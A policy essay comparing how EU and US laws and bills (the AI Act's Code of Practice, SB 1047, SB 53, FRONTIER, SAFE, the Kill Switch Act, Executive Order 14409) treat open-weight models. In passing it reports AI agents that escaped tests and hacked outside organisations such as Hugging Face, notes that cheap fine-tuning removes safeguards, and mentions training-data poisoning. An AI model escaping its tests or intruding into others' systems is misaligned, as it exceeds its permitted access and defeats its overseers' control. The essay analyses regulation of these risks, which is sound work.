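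Someone who modifies Llama becomes the provider of the modified model only if they use more than a third of the original training compute, which is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That corresponds to 5.2 trillion tokens of further training and about $18 million in chip time. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens takes 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, about 520,000 times less than the threshold, and costs about $34. Practically everyone who adapts open models therefore avoids becoming a provider, including anyone who fine-tunes one to remove its safeguards. The Commission justifies the one-third test partly by arguing that the original developer cannot foresee how larger modifications would change the risk. This implies that developers should foresee the effects of smaller ones, so Meta would have to consider such cheap fine-tuning in its own risk assessment.

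A leading open-weight model from 2026 comes out differently. Z.ai released GLM-5, a predecessor of the model that Hugging Face used to analyse the July attack, under the MIT licence in February. The company reports 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (2.85 × 10^13) = 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP

That total leaves the model below 10^25 FLOP, unless later training and private synthetic data added almost half as much again. If the model is below 10^25 and the Commission does not designate it, Z.ai can use the exemption and needs only the copyright policy and data summary. A third of this total is 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $3 million of chip time.

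### What the Code of Practice asks of open-weight developers

Developers can show they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter contains ten commitments for models with systemic risk. Most of the work these commitments require comes before release, when open-weight and closed developers are in much the same position.

| What the safety chapter asks for | What an open-weight developer can do |
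|---|---|
| A written safety framework, with people responsible for risk and the resources they need | All of it before release |
| Identifying risks, testing the model and deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable | All of it before release, including tests of fine-tuned copies |
| Filtering the training data and teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests | All of it before release, though users may undo the refusals |
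| Filtering requests and answers, or limiting access to vetted users | Only on its own service |
| Protecting the weights from theft | Until release, when the commitment ends |
| A report on the model for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers | Before release, with later updates |
| Monitoring after release | Follow public forums, feedback and bug reports, but not private use |
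| Reporting serious incidents | Only incidents it hears about |
| Restricting or withdrawing a model if its risk proves unacceptable | Stop distributing it, but not recall copies |

The chapter gives request filters and user vetting as examples, so a developer may choose other safeguards that suit how it releases the model. These must be robust enough against attacks, including fine-tuning, which is the hardest requirement for open-weight models to meet. The developer must either build safeguards that survive fine-tuning or show that the model would pose an acceptable risk without them. If it can do neither, it can still sell access to the model as a closed service, but it cannot publish the weights while complying with the Code.

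The complaint about impossible duties is therefore partly right. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a model's life, which the European Commission says includes the period when people are using it. But the Act also asks for proportionate measures, and no court has yet decided whether a developer breaks the law by failing to fix copies that other people hold.

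Some commitments, such as the one on staffing, will be easier for a large company to meet. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is done properly. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A bank or a technology giant already has departments like these, whereas a laboratory with forty employees would have to take people away from research. The same publication treats proportionality as a principle for interpreting the commitment, so the laboratory may be allowed a simpler arrangement.

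The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, then the best-known American developer of open-weight models, refused to sign, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on the list. Mistral's signature suggests that a company can publish weights and still accept the Code, but most of the signatories with frontier models sell them as closed services. (The more than 180 organisations that Xinhua mentions signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.)

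Developers who don't sign have to demonstrate compliance another way, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. The Commission may also reduce a signatory's fine for what it has done under the Code. Signing therefore benefits companies that find the Code convenient. However, the Commission also promised to take particular account of the difficulties of companies that had not released a systemic-risk model before August 2025, which favours newcomers.

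### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests went to leading developers and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, did not name the companies.

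In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests and hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it later asked for more detail, including how the incidents had affected the EU, what the companies had changed, and whether new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. In early December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Lawyers doubt whether the Act applies, because the incidents happened during testing and the Act exempts research.

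The only companies publicly known to be under scrutiny are two large closed developers, both of which signed the Code. This counts against the idea that the EU enforces the Act for their benefit. But four months is a short time, and the companies Virkkunen did not name may include an open-weight developer.

The Commission has also faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In November, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want officials to be able to check claims about compute and test results. With an open-weight model, anyone can count the parameters and repeat many of the tests, but they must still rely on the developer for the number of training tokens.

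### Too narrow, or too easy to claim?

Open-source advocates tend to find the exemption too narrow. *Open Source and AI*, an analysis by the French consultancy inno3, criticises the Act for interpreting open source narrowly. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* welcomes the recognition of open source but warns developers that the exemptions "are not blank cheques". A non-profit with a small model still has to write a copyright policy and summarise its training data. A developer gets no exemption for being open if its model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

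Defenders can reply that each remaining duty addresses a problem that publishing the weights does not solve. This is convincing for copyright and safety tests, but less so for the rule on monetisation, because a developer that charges large businesses may publish exactly the same weights and documents as one that charges nobody. The rule also makes one of open developers' few sources of income slightly more expensive. But a broader exemption from these three duties probably wouldn't lead to many more open releases, because writing documentation is cheap compared with training a model.

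The opposite worry is that the exemption rewards false claims of openness, a practice critics call open-washing. A developer can keep its training data and code secret and still qualify, though the Open Source Initiative would not call such a model open source. No official checks the claim beforehand, so developers decide for themselves whether they meet the conditions and can stop preparing the documents.

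The Commission's conditions partly address false claims of openness. They exclude licences like Meta's, whatever the company calls its model, and the duty to summarise training data covers information that such developers tend to withhold. Developers also gain little from a false claim, since they only avoid preparing two sets of documents and appointing a representative, and models with systemic risk are not exempt even if they are open. The weak point is detection. Companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office if its developer breaks the rules, and a licence is easy to read, but a company that gets a useful model free has little reason to report missing documents.

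## How American state laws and federal bills treat open-weight models

Safety duties in California and New York begin at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B would have needed 2.6 times its actual training compute to reach the state threshold, and GLM-5 about fifteen times.

The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Companies training a model above it had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the results of safety tests and how they protected the weights. The order did not restrict open release. It asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the Commerce Department, to study models whose weights are widely available. In July 2024 the NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights. It did not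 rule out later restrictions, and advised the government to collect evidence, weigh the added risks against the benefits, and be ready to act if the balance changed. That advice depends on officials noticing the change before somebody publishes the model in question, because a later restriction can apply only to future models.

### SB 1047 and copies the developer does not control

A month later, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, written by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". Open-weight developers feared that early versions of the bill required them to be able to shut down every copy in the world. The version that passed defined a full shutdown as stopping the training, the model and its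 derivatives where these were "controlled by a developer". The complaint about impossible duties therefore fails on this point, since Meta, for example, would have had to be able to shut down copies on its own servers but not those run by others.

The rules for derivative models were harder on open developers. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model took over responsibility for the result only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At the chip prices assumed earlier, that much compute costs about $42 million. Otherwise, the new version remained a derivative of the original. Before release, the original developer had to take reasonable care to build safeguards to stop the model and its derivatives from causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It could not release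 the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable.

A developer could have tried to comply with this before release by testing how easily fine-tuning removed the safeguards. But if a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning removed them from a really dangerous model, the developer would have struggled to argue that the remaining risk was reasonable. The bill came close to banning the open release of such a model, and its defenders could fairly say that this was the intention. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma are right that SB 1047 posed a problem for open developers, though the shutdown duty was not the main reason. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

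### The state laws now on the books

After the veto, state bills in California, New York and Michigan focused less on liability and more on transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill, but amendments brought it close to California's law.

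| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Compute line | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue line for the heavier duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents | Much the same, with disclosures to a new state office |
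| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois has since enacted a third law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

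SB 53 does not exempt open-weight developers, but its provisions take them into account. A developer "deploys" a model by making it available for others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, which includes publishing the weights. The safety framework must explain how the company protects its unreleased weights from theft or tampering, so this duty ends when the company publishes them. A person becomes a frontier developer only if they themselves use enough compute to meet the statute's threshold, so a start-up that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it for $34 does not inherit the duties of the company that trained it. The statute directs state officials to consult the open-source community when they consider changing these definitions.

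Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that safety proposals too often assume one company develops a product, controls its distribution and governs what happens afterwards. In recent California debates, open-source developers identified bills that made this assumption and got them changed while keeping their safety aims. This is evidence that the legislature was not set on protecting closed companies. Slater adds that securing such changes takes technical and legal expertise, which volunteers have less of than a company with a policy department.

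The duties are light. A small developer above the compute line has to publish a report when it deploys a model and report critical incidents, but California's fines apply only to developers above the revenue line. For a developer that has spent $140 million on chip time, the maximum fine is about $1 million, or 0.7 per cent of that sum. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to 10 per cent of the training compute's cost, or $14 million, for a first violation that did serious harm. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing SB 53 to matter in other states and abroad, so the light treatment may spread.

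### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Congress has passed no equivalent law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to a summary from Obernolte's office, the draft would have given a statutory basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework proposed until then, but thinks it would have done more harm than good because it would have overridden so many state laws.

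The draft applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, whereas the state laws use revenue only to identify large developers. A laboratory with billions from investors but nothing to sell, or a non-profit that gave its weights away, could therefore have trained a frontier model without any obligations under the draft.

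On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill has three tiers, each adding duties to those of the tier below, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | A transparency report with each new model; reports of critical safety incidents |
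| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | A published safety framework; a yearly independent audit; registration; reports of catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government |

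The bill measures revenue and spending over the preceding 36 months and counts affiliated companies. Requiring companies to meet both thresholds deals fairly well with the problem of fixed costs. The $5 million duty from the earlier example would cost a company with $50 million in revenue a tenth of that revenue. But a company in the second tier must also have spent $1 billion on AI in three years, or about $333 million a year, so the duty adds at most 1.5 per cent to its spending. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, who presents the link to AI spending as a way to spare smaller innovators.

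The revenue test also helps developers who publish their weights, because they usually earn less from their models. A laboratory that spent $12 billion of its investors' money and earned $40 million would stay in the lowest tier. The test may be too generous, since a free model is no safer than one that makes money. A company like Meta could not get into the lowest tier by moving its open models into a subsidiary, because the parent's revenue would still count.

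The federal bill is less settled than California's law on how to treat people who modify models. Its 10^26 compute threshold counts both the original training and any later "substantial modification", so a downloaded model that is already above the threshold stays above it after a small amount of fine-tuning. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write criteria for what counts as substantial. If those criteria are loose, a university group could have to file federal reports on a model that it mostly did not train. The same official could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Raising them would keep the law from covering ever smaller developers as chips get cheaper, but without the power to lower them, the official could not bring in distilled models that are capable but cheap to train.

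Trahan has since revised the bill, which now leaves stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The July version would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and a summary from Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. Obernolte has not joined the revised bill, although Trahan says they are still talking. The change could hurt open developers, since each additional set of state forms adds a fixed cost. So far that cost looks small, because California and New York reserve their heavier duties for companies with $500 million in revenue.

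### MONITOR and the SAFE AI Act

Two stronger federal proposals came out in the same weeks. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, a date given by Targeted News Service. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The differences described below are drawn from Hashim and colleagues' account.

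| | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| What a release depends on | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Meeting government safety standards; the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| Republican backing | None formally | None | One of three sponsors |

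MONITOR would in effect write into law the Trump administration's current practice of reviewing models before release. SAFE goes further, because evaluators would also test models before companies use them internally. CAISI could order developers to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency powers would apply almost immediately.

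### A test before release

Before release, an open-weight developer can submit a model for testing as easily as a closed developer can, since it still has the only copy. But it matters which version the evaluators test. A closed model reaches users behind its developer's filters, so it makes sense to test the model and filters together. Users of an open-weight model can leave out the filters and fine-tune away its refusals, so a serious evaluator would do the same. Two equally capable models could then get different results under one standard. This burdens open release, but it follows from a real difference in risk. The burden would become unfair if the evaluators ignored what people can already download.

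The July bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Instructions in a library book therefore do not count against a new model, but instructions available only from an existing open-weight model still might. This is stricter than marginal risk as most researchers define it, because an American developer could have to treat its model as dangerous for giving help that a downloaded Chinese model already gives. A developer could argue that the definition's weapons clause covers only assistance that is "not otherwise publicly available", and that a free download is public.

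Another provision helps open developers by having the verification organisations judge whether a company has reduced risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Wider access and outside research would presumably count as benefits, so a developer could cite them in defence of an open release. Under the July bill, only the very large developers, perhaps five companies, would face this assessment. A smaller open-weight laboratory would have to publish its risk assessments but would not need an outside body to approve them.

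MONITOR's approval requirement also raises a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required a state film-licensing board to decide quickly, go to court promptly to block a film, and bear the burden of proof. Similar rules would help small AI developers even if courts decided that weights are not speech, because a deadline would limit how much money a start-up loses while it waits for approval.

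### Incident reports from other people's computers

SB 53 ordinarily gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so an open-weight developer does not break the law by failing to report an incident it missed on a private server. The developer can therefore comply, but the state learns less from this reporting than it would about a closed model.

The definitions of a critical incident also fit open models imperfectly. The state laws mostly count a theft of weights or a loss of control only if it does actual harm. FRONTIER counts unauthorised access to the weights, or unauthorised modification of them, even if no harm follows. Downloading weights that a company has published is authorised. But if the licence forbids users to remove the safeguards and someone posts a version without them, the developer might have to report an unauthorised modification within 72 hours.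 Popular models attract many such versions. A developer could avoid the problem by choosing a licence that lets users remove the safeguards, which would be a strange result for a safety law. The Under Secretary could settle the matter with one sentence excluding copies made from a lawful release.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk handles loss of control better. It refers to a model that evades the control of its developer "or a user of such model", so a downloaded model that obeys the person running it has not evaded control, even though its developer cannot control it. SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical incidents, which partly makes up for what open developers cannot see. Hugging Face, for example, was well placed to describe the July attack because it was the victim.

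### Suspending a model that anyone can download

Under the July version of FRONTIER, the Commerce Secretary could order a developer to suspend or restrict its development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

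These powers cover what the developer does, so an open-weight company could comply by taking down its copy, closing its own service and stopping further training. It would not owe $10 million a day for copies on other people's machines, but the order would achieve much less than one against a closed provider. The order might not even reach the websites that host the weights, since a host is not a frontier developer unless it also trains frontier models. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

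The Secretary must also lift an order once the developer has met its conditions or the risk has passed. Once weights are published, the risk may never pass, so the conditions would have to be ones the developer can meet, such as removing the files and warning users. An order achieves little after publication, which gives the Secretary good reason to issue it before, and governments generally will want more control over the release of open models if they have little power to recall them.

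The AI Kill Switch Act is a much greater threat to open release. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on the same day as FRONTIER. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), developers of the most advanced systems would have to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. A developer gives up that ability when it publishes a model's weights. If the duty covers every copy, publishing weights would break the law, however safe the model has turned out to be. If it covers only systems the developer runs, open release would stay legal, but the government would gain little power over it. SB 1047 chose the narrower scope with the words "controlled by a developer",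 and any federal shutdown duty needs to define its scope just as clearly.

The two July bills also put different departments in charge. Under FRONTIER, federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through an order from the Commerce Secretary. The Kill Switch Act would give the power to Homeland Security, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. People who worry about security agencies controlling AI have reason to prefer FRONTIER.

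### Liability for what modified copies do

Congress could make open release too expensive without banning it by adopting strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful. Interest in the idea is growing, but Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that it might not work, could curtail open-source development, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

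Open-weight developers are more exposed to the cost of accidents because it is harder for them to fund and buy insurance. Suppose 100,000 organisations use a model, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that costs $50 million. The expected damage is $5 million a year. The provider of a closed model can add $50 to each customer's annual bill and buy insurance. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't bill its users. It also doesn't know how many there are or what they use the model for, so an insurer would struggle to price a policy.

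The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This is narrower than liability for misuse, since a criminal who removes a model's safeguards and orders it to attack a hospital intends the attack. The provision seems aimed at cases like the July break-in, when models did something nobody had asked for. OpenAI was running those models itself, so it is easy to say who should be liable.

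Fault is harder to assign when a company downloads a model, fine-tunes it to manage its network, and the model breaks into a supplier's network, because the fault might lie in the original training or in the fine-tuning. American courts have faced this problem with machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court held that a manufacturer is not responsible when someone else substantially alters a safe product and the alteration causes the injury.

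Applied to AI, that rule would leave developers liable for the weights as they published them, and modifiers for what they changed. This division is sensible, and easier for open developers to accept than liability for every derivative. One objection is that a modifier may be too poor to pay, which leaves the victim without compensation. Another is that a developer knows before release that a model's safeguards, unlike a steel gate, take little effort to remove and that somebody will remove them. A court might decide that weights with such fragile safeguards were never a safe product. SB 1047 reflected roughly that view for the worst harms, and a federal statute that doesn't mention modified copies would leave the question to judges.

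### Would the SAFE AI Act end open-weight releases?

None of the SAFE draft's provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe bans the publication of model weights outright, though critics say the draft would amount to a ban. A developer can let government evaluators test its model and can try to meet the standards before release. The limits on capability growth and the rules on human oversight apply to how a company develops models, and an open-weight company can follow them too. If the draft's thresholds resemble those in the other American laws, most open-weight developers' models would be too small to be covered.

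The critics have a point about the most capable open models, though. The government would write the standards later. If those standards require a model to remain safe after determined fine-tuning, which no developer can yet guarantee, then no really dangerous model could pass with its weights public. The liability provision would deter even developers whose models had passed, unless it excluded modified copies. Together, the standards and the liability provision could keep frontier models closed even if the law never mentioned open weights. "End" is too strong a word for the effect on open models in general, but it may be accurate for those at the frontier, depending on how the standards treat fine-tuning and who is liable for derivatives.

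The sponsors have not answered this criticism directly. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) includes statements from all three, and none mentions open weights. Jacobs calls the emergency power "targeted" and reserves it for serious and immediate danger. Maloy promises companies clear rules and an outside check on their work. Beyer asks for more feedback on the text, so an open developer could reasonably request the two clarifications, much as developers did in California.

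### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

Instead of an exemption, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, has proposed giving AI companies protection from antitrust law in return for releasing their weights on a schedule. The protection has some value to them because American law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, and a private plaintiff who wins such a case collects three times the damages. If the leading laboratories agreed to hold back a dangerous model, they would risk a lawsuit even if their reasons were good.

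Releasing a model's weights on a schedule also costs a company less than releasing them immediately, because it can sell access while the model is new. In Qiu and colleagues' game, the developer of a strong model would rather pay the penalty than open the model, because opening it would take away nearly all the developer's income. A developer might accept losing only the last, least profitable part of that income.

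The scheme's effect would depend on how long after launch the weights were published. Open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, so weights published after 18 months would be 11 to 14 months behind the best open models by then. They would be useful to researchers but would do little harm to any company's business. Weights published after three months would compete with commercial models, but there would be less time to discover that a model is dangerous. The scheme would therefore need a way to postpone a release on safety grounds. A company still making good money from its model would be tempted to use that option, so someone else would have to decide.

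The bargain also gives large companies a privilege at the start but requires openness only later. Laboratories allowed to coordinate on safety could use their meetings to agree on prices, or on standards that open rivals cannot meet. Congress could reduce that danger by protecting only written agreements about specific safety measures and ending the protection for any company that misses a release date.

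## Security reviews by US agencies and the fear of military control

While Congress debated these bills, the Trump administration set up its own review and gave a leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department agency that intercepts foreign communications. People who already distrusted safety rules saw this as a step towards military control of AI.

The fear of military control covers several outcomes. Safety law might bind the public but exempt the armed forces. Security agencies might see models before anyone else and test them against secret standards. States and a few contractors might keep the strongest systems for themselves. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, companies could decide to sell their best models only to governments, even if no law required it.

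Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, gave an early statement of the fear in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to proposals to license the development of frontier models. Howard argued that if AI becomes as powerful as the supporters of licensing expect, people with full access to the models will have enormous power over people without it. Licensing would reserve that access for a few companies and for governments that can pressure them. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses and leave development open, so that society could defend itself.

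The argument depends on wide access helping defenders at least as much as attackers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubts this for biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence takes years. Publishing weights also doesn't give everyone equal power, since a government with 100,000 chips can run far more copies of a model than a student with one.

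In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that the debate over compute thresholds and the release of weights has focused on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected existing military uses of AI, such as surveillance and choosing targets. Personal data in a commercial model's training set can also serve these purposes. Commercial models give enemies new ways to attack a military system too, for instance by planting false material in the training data. They suggest that it may be necessary to keep military AI separate from commercial models. Their work supports the complaint that safety policy overlooks the armed forces, but it offers little support for Howard's remedy, because they count the wide availability of commercial models among the dangers.

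### Military exemptions in the legal texts

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private contractor. The preamble explains that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is better suited to regulating warfare. If an army later lends its system to the police, the Act applies to that use.

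The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption for general-purpose models. Although Mistral supplies the French armed forces, it still has duties under the Act for any model it also offers to the public. But if a ministry trained a model purely for its own military use, the Commission would have no power under the Act to examine it, no matter how capable it was.

The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, as does California's SB 53. Developers still have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents, but their risk assessments can ignore harm that the government causes lawfully. A company that supplies a model for planning air strikes would not count the deaths from those strikes, though it would count the danger of a foreign spy stealing the model. The word "lawful" offers some protection, but officials of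 the same government would often decide what is lawful, and might do so in secret.

These texts do restrict the public more than the armed forces. But the exclusions apply equally to open-weight and closed developers, and neither gives an army the right to see or take anyone's model. Evidence for that part of the fear has to come from the executive branch's actions.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

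President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to design the following process:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities and set the threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model is above the threshold, after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA.
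3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
4. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The order adds that none of this authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or publishing models. That disclaimer applies only to the section on reviews, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including export controls. Ten days later the government used export controls against Anthropic.

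Early access makes sense if a model is good at finding software flaws, because defenders need it before attackers get it. The order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate repairing such flaws, and directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to suitable tools. But the NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as defending American ones, so it may sometimes prefer that a flaw stay unrepaired.

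Under an earlier draft, the government would have asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Thirty days adds fairly little to the lead the government would already have over people who rely on downloaded models. If a developer released its model to partners and the public on the same day, the existing gap of four to seven months in cyber capabilities would become five to eight. The gap could grow further because the 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, and the order doesn't limit how long those partners can have it before the public does.

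The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the order puts an intelligence agency in charge of a judgement that could have gone to NIST, the civilian standards agency. Because the tests are classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and the public cannot comment on the criteria as it usually can when an agency sets a standard. The firm also expects the trusted-partner system to give some companies a commercial advantage, and warns that voluntary arrangements tend to become standards that everyone must meet.

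Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI for national security. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) quotes the memorandum's instruction to make the best frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals". This confirms that the government wants to use the strongest systems itself, but it is not evidence that it wants to keep them from everyone else. The research service also notes that a developer can decline the review.

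### The August framework and its exemption for open models

On 4 August, White House staff described the finished framework to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not make clear what either criterion means. Open models are exempt, and under a further provision nothing in the framework should restrict them after release. During the review, the developer of a closed model limits its own employees' access to the model, stores it in a high-security environment and logs everyone who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration share the work, so the NSA does not control the review alone.

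Accounts differ slightly on which open models are exempt. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering those made by American companies, while *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that it covers open models in general. The difference may not matter in practice, because only the makers of closed American models are asked to submit anything under the framework, according to the Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026).

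The White House has kept the text secret, so explanations of the exemption come from outsiders. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes it partly to an industry campaign. Dahlkamp and colleagues mention that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones, and say the administration wanted to limit security risks without slowing the industry so much that China would overtake it.

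Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, offers a fuller defence in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). He argues that users modify an open model within days of its release, so a federal test of the original would soon be out of date but would still make the model look officially approved. He adds that mandatory tests would favour large companies that can afford them. He would rather test AI agents where they run, with their actual tools and permissions, because a model in a repository can't do anything until someone connects it to something.

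His point about modified models is weaker than it seems, because testers can fine-tune the model themselves first. The cost argument depends on who has to take part. A month's wait would cost the start-up in the earlier example $4 million, but a review limited to state-of-the-art models would mostly involve companies that could afford it. Testing the running system is a good idea for a bank or a power company, but it would not cover a criminal who runs the model at home.

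The exemption leaves the review to fall on the largest closed developers, whereas the usual complaint is that safety rules favour large institutions. Ramkumar names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the companies most likely to have to cooperate, and reports that OpenAI delayed its latest models while officials completed the framework. Executives told the Journal that skipping the voluntary review would be risky, particularly if someone later found a safety problem.

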